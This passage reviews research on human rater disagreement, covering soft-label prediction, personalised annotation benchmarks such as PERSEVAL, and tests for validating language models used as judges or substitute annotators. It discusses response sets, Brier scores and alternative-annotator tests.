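| Dataset | Items | Raters | Distance to soft label (best, baseline) | Error for individual raters (best, baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm of replies, 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.75, 1.17 | 0.16, 0.24 |
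| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Similar questions, −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.98, 3.23 | 0.08, 0.36 |
| VariErr's sentence pairs, one or more of three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.23, 0.60 | 0.12, 0.35 |

Predicting individuals was hardest for irony, where only the winning team, Opt-ICL, did significantly better than the baseline. On the same data, the team BoN Appetite, which combined repeated outputs from a language model, ranked above the baseline on soft labels (0.47 against 0.52) but below it on individual labels, with an error rate of 0.41 against 0.32. We would expect this from a system that can roughly predict how people split but not who is on which side.

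Opt-ICL's distance of 0.42 is better than it looks, because the irony data have only about five raters per post. If those raters are a random sample, and between 10% and 50% of people would give the less common label, even a system that predicted the population's exact split would have an average distance of 0.24 to 0.38.

The overall rankings for the two tasks were similar, with the same three teams at the top of both. All three predicted individual labels first and derived the soft labels from them. Modelling individuals can therefore help predict the distribution of labels, at least when the system has seen earlier labels from the same raters.

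The winning system, Opt-ICL, gained a great deal from examples of how each person had labelled other items, and almost nothing from age, gender and other demographic traits. This agrees with the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. However, the McMaster team, which used a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions.

The low errors on the two smallest datasets should be interpreted with some caution because the three leading systems used the raters' written explanations, which often reveal the label. A system that can read a rater's reasons for a test item has little left to predict. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

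### Predicting people the system has not seen

A deployed system has to serve people who didn't label its training data. To test for this, *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on labels from one group of raters and tests it on another group, called users. The system may receive a user's traits, a few of the user's earlier labels, or both.

PERSEVAL scores a system on each pairing of a text with a user, and reports an overall F1 score as well as averages by user, text and trait. The average by user stops a few people with thousands of labels from dominating the result. The average by trait can show that a system predicts some groups' labels less well, such as those of older users.

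Lo and colleagues tried this on five English datasets. The table gives the overall F1 score, from 0 to 1, of RoBERTa, a small language model that was not trained on the test texts.

| Dataset | Text only | Text and user's traits | Text, user's identity and a few earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Abusive posts about Brexit | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.512 |
| Hate speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
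| Offensive posts | 0.665 | not available | 0.665 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.434 |

Information about the user clearly helped only on DICES. Every rater there judged all 350 conversations, so the model could learn from many people's opinions of the same item, though from comparatively few texts.

Two larger models, which received instructions instead of training, gave mixed results. Lo and colleagues' figures don't support their statement that every way of adding information about users beat the baseline except for one model on hate speech. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a person with the user's traits lowered its score from 0.529 to 0.484 on irony and from 0.593 to 0.515 on hate speech. Showing it five of the user's earlier labels instead raised the scores to about 0.55 and 0.63, but lowered the Brexit score from 0.502 to 0.330. The Brexit data have only six raters,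 so that result depends heavily on who they were.

### Do larger models match divided opinion better?

A model that does well on agreed items may not be the best at predicting disagreement. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested this on 300 posts about a German state election, all of which TikTok had removed. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They agreed well on whether it was political (alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was intolerant (0.48), aimed to amuse or provoke (0.55), or encouraged reflection (0.38).

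The researchers ran three sizes of two model families five times on every post. For the first two questions, they compared the models' majority answers with people's. For the other three, they used the Brier score, where lower is better. They describe it as the mean squared difference between the share of runs that answered "yes" and the share of people who did.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Intolerant | Amusing or provocative | Encourages reflection |
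|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (3) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (72) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues overstate their finding that larger models tend to do best where people agree but often fall behind medium-sized ones where people disagree. The medium Gemma model did clearly better than the largest on two of the three divisive questions, but it also matched the largest on the two questions where people agreed. In the Qwen family, the largest model was best overall on the agreed questions and best on every divisive one except intolerance. Three divisive questions are also too few to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the subject.

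A program that always predicts a 50% split never has a Brier score above 0.25, because its prediction is never more than 0.5 from the true share. All six models scored worse than 0.25 on whether a post was amusing or provocative. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident, so they give the same answer in every run even when people are divided. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

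### Should a system match the spread at all?

Scoring a system on how well it matches the distribution of labels makes sense if the system is meant to predict how an audience will react, or to find comments a moderator should look at again. It makes less sense for a website that has to treat similar comments alike.

Soft scoring also rewards a system for reproducing mistakes. In the quiz where nine of ten people name Sydney as Australia's capital, a system that answers "Canberra" with certainty has a soft accuracy of 0.1, while one that answers "Sydney" has 0.9. Lo and colleagues restrict their framework to tasks without a single correct answer. They also repeat a warning from Fortuna and colleagues that, although knowing how white supremacists view hate speech could be informative, training a system on their labels would hurt the people they target.

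A system's probabilities can also be ambiguous. A probability of 0.6 for "neutral" may be a prediction that 60% of people would choose that label, or 60% confidence that it is the one right answer. Soft scoring gives both the same score. Designers can reduce the ambiguity by asking the system what share of people would choose each label, instead of sampling its own answer many times.

### Forced choice and automated judges

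When a language model judges other systems' outputs in place of people, researchers usually validate it by measuring how often its labels match the raters' majority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can favour the wrong judge on tasks where several labels are reasonable, which the paper calls indeterminate.

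The problem comes from forced choice, in which a rater must pick one label even if two seem reasonable. A response set instead lets the rater mark every reasonable label. Suppose 30% of raters pick "toxic" for a comment under forced choice, and three in ten of the 70% who pick "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The share of raters who accept "toxic" is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

| | Picks "toxic" under forced choice | Accepts "toxic" in a response set |
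|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 51% |
| Judge 1 | 51% | 51% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 30% |

Judge 1 interprets the comment as people do, but picks "toxic" whenever it finds both labels reasonable. Judge 2 matches people's forced choices perfectly, so the usual check would select it. But if the website hides comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, Judge 1 makes the right decision and Judge 2 makes the wrong one.

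Forced-choice data alone can't reveal this, because many different response sets would produce the same 30%. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets directly, using

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k (H_{ik} - J_{ik})^2 ,$$

where $H_{ik}$ is the share of people whose response set for item $i$ includes label $k$, $J_{ik}$ is the same share for repeated answers from the judge, and $N$ is the number of items.

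They tested this on 11 rating tasks, including SNLI and summaries from SummEval. Models resolved the same kind of uncertainty very differently. When a model rating the fluency of summaries had picked the negative label, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure of this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate was 28 percentage points further off.

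The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and reports that the usual methods select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. That figure is the largest loss, not a typical one, and it depends on assumptions about human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of possible sets, based on the range they had observed in the models.

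The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters when to use it. Where that is impractical, researchers can collect response sets, though these take raters more effort. Researchers can also supplement old data with a small set of new ratings. With only 100 ratings that included both a forced choice and a response set, the new measure selected judges almost as well as with complete information. If researchers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the whole distribution of labels instead of the majority label.

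### Can a model replace a human rater?

A high match rate doesn't show whether a judge is good enough, because human raters also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual people. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
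2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

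Suppose that, on 100 items, the model does better than one rater on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.1, the model's shortfall of 0.05 is within the limit, but the result isn't significant (t = −0.84). With 1,000 items and the same proportions, t is −2.7 and the model passes against this rater, although it still does worse than the rater more often than it does better. Passing therefore means that the model is an acceptable substitute for a person at its price, but not necessarily better.

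Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four kinds of instructions on ten datasets. Nine of the datasets had at least one combination of model and instructions that passed, but each dataset was tested with up to 24 combinations, so a typical model may pass on fewer.

The test favours models that give the majority label. For example, a model that answers "neutral" for the man and the train never loses, although it never represents the reasonable minority. If we leave out a rater who chose "entailment", six of the other nine raters agree with the model and only two with that rater. If we leave out a rater who chose "neutral", the model and the rater tie. Calderon and colleagues propose a version that gives more weight to minority opinions in subjective tasks.

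Crowd data pose another problem because different people usually label different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such data. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one human label per item with the model's. The model passes if, within a set margin, agreement is not significantly lower in the mixed panels than in the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. A model should also be tested again when the rating scale changes, because the numbers on a scale can shift its scores.

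Both tests compare the model's judgments with people's, not with the correct answers. If the raters and the model both prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, the model will pass easily, and using it will make it simpler to repeat the same mistake.
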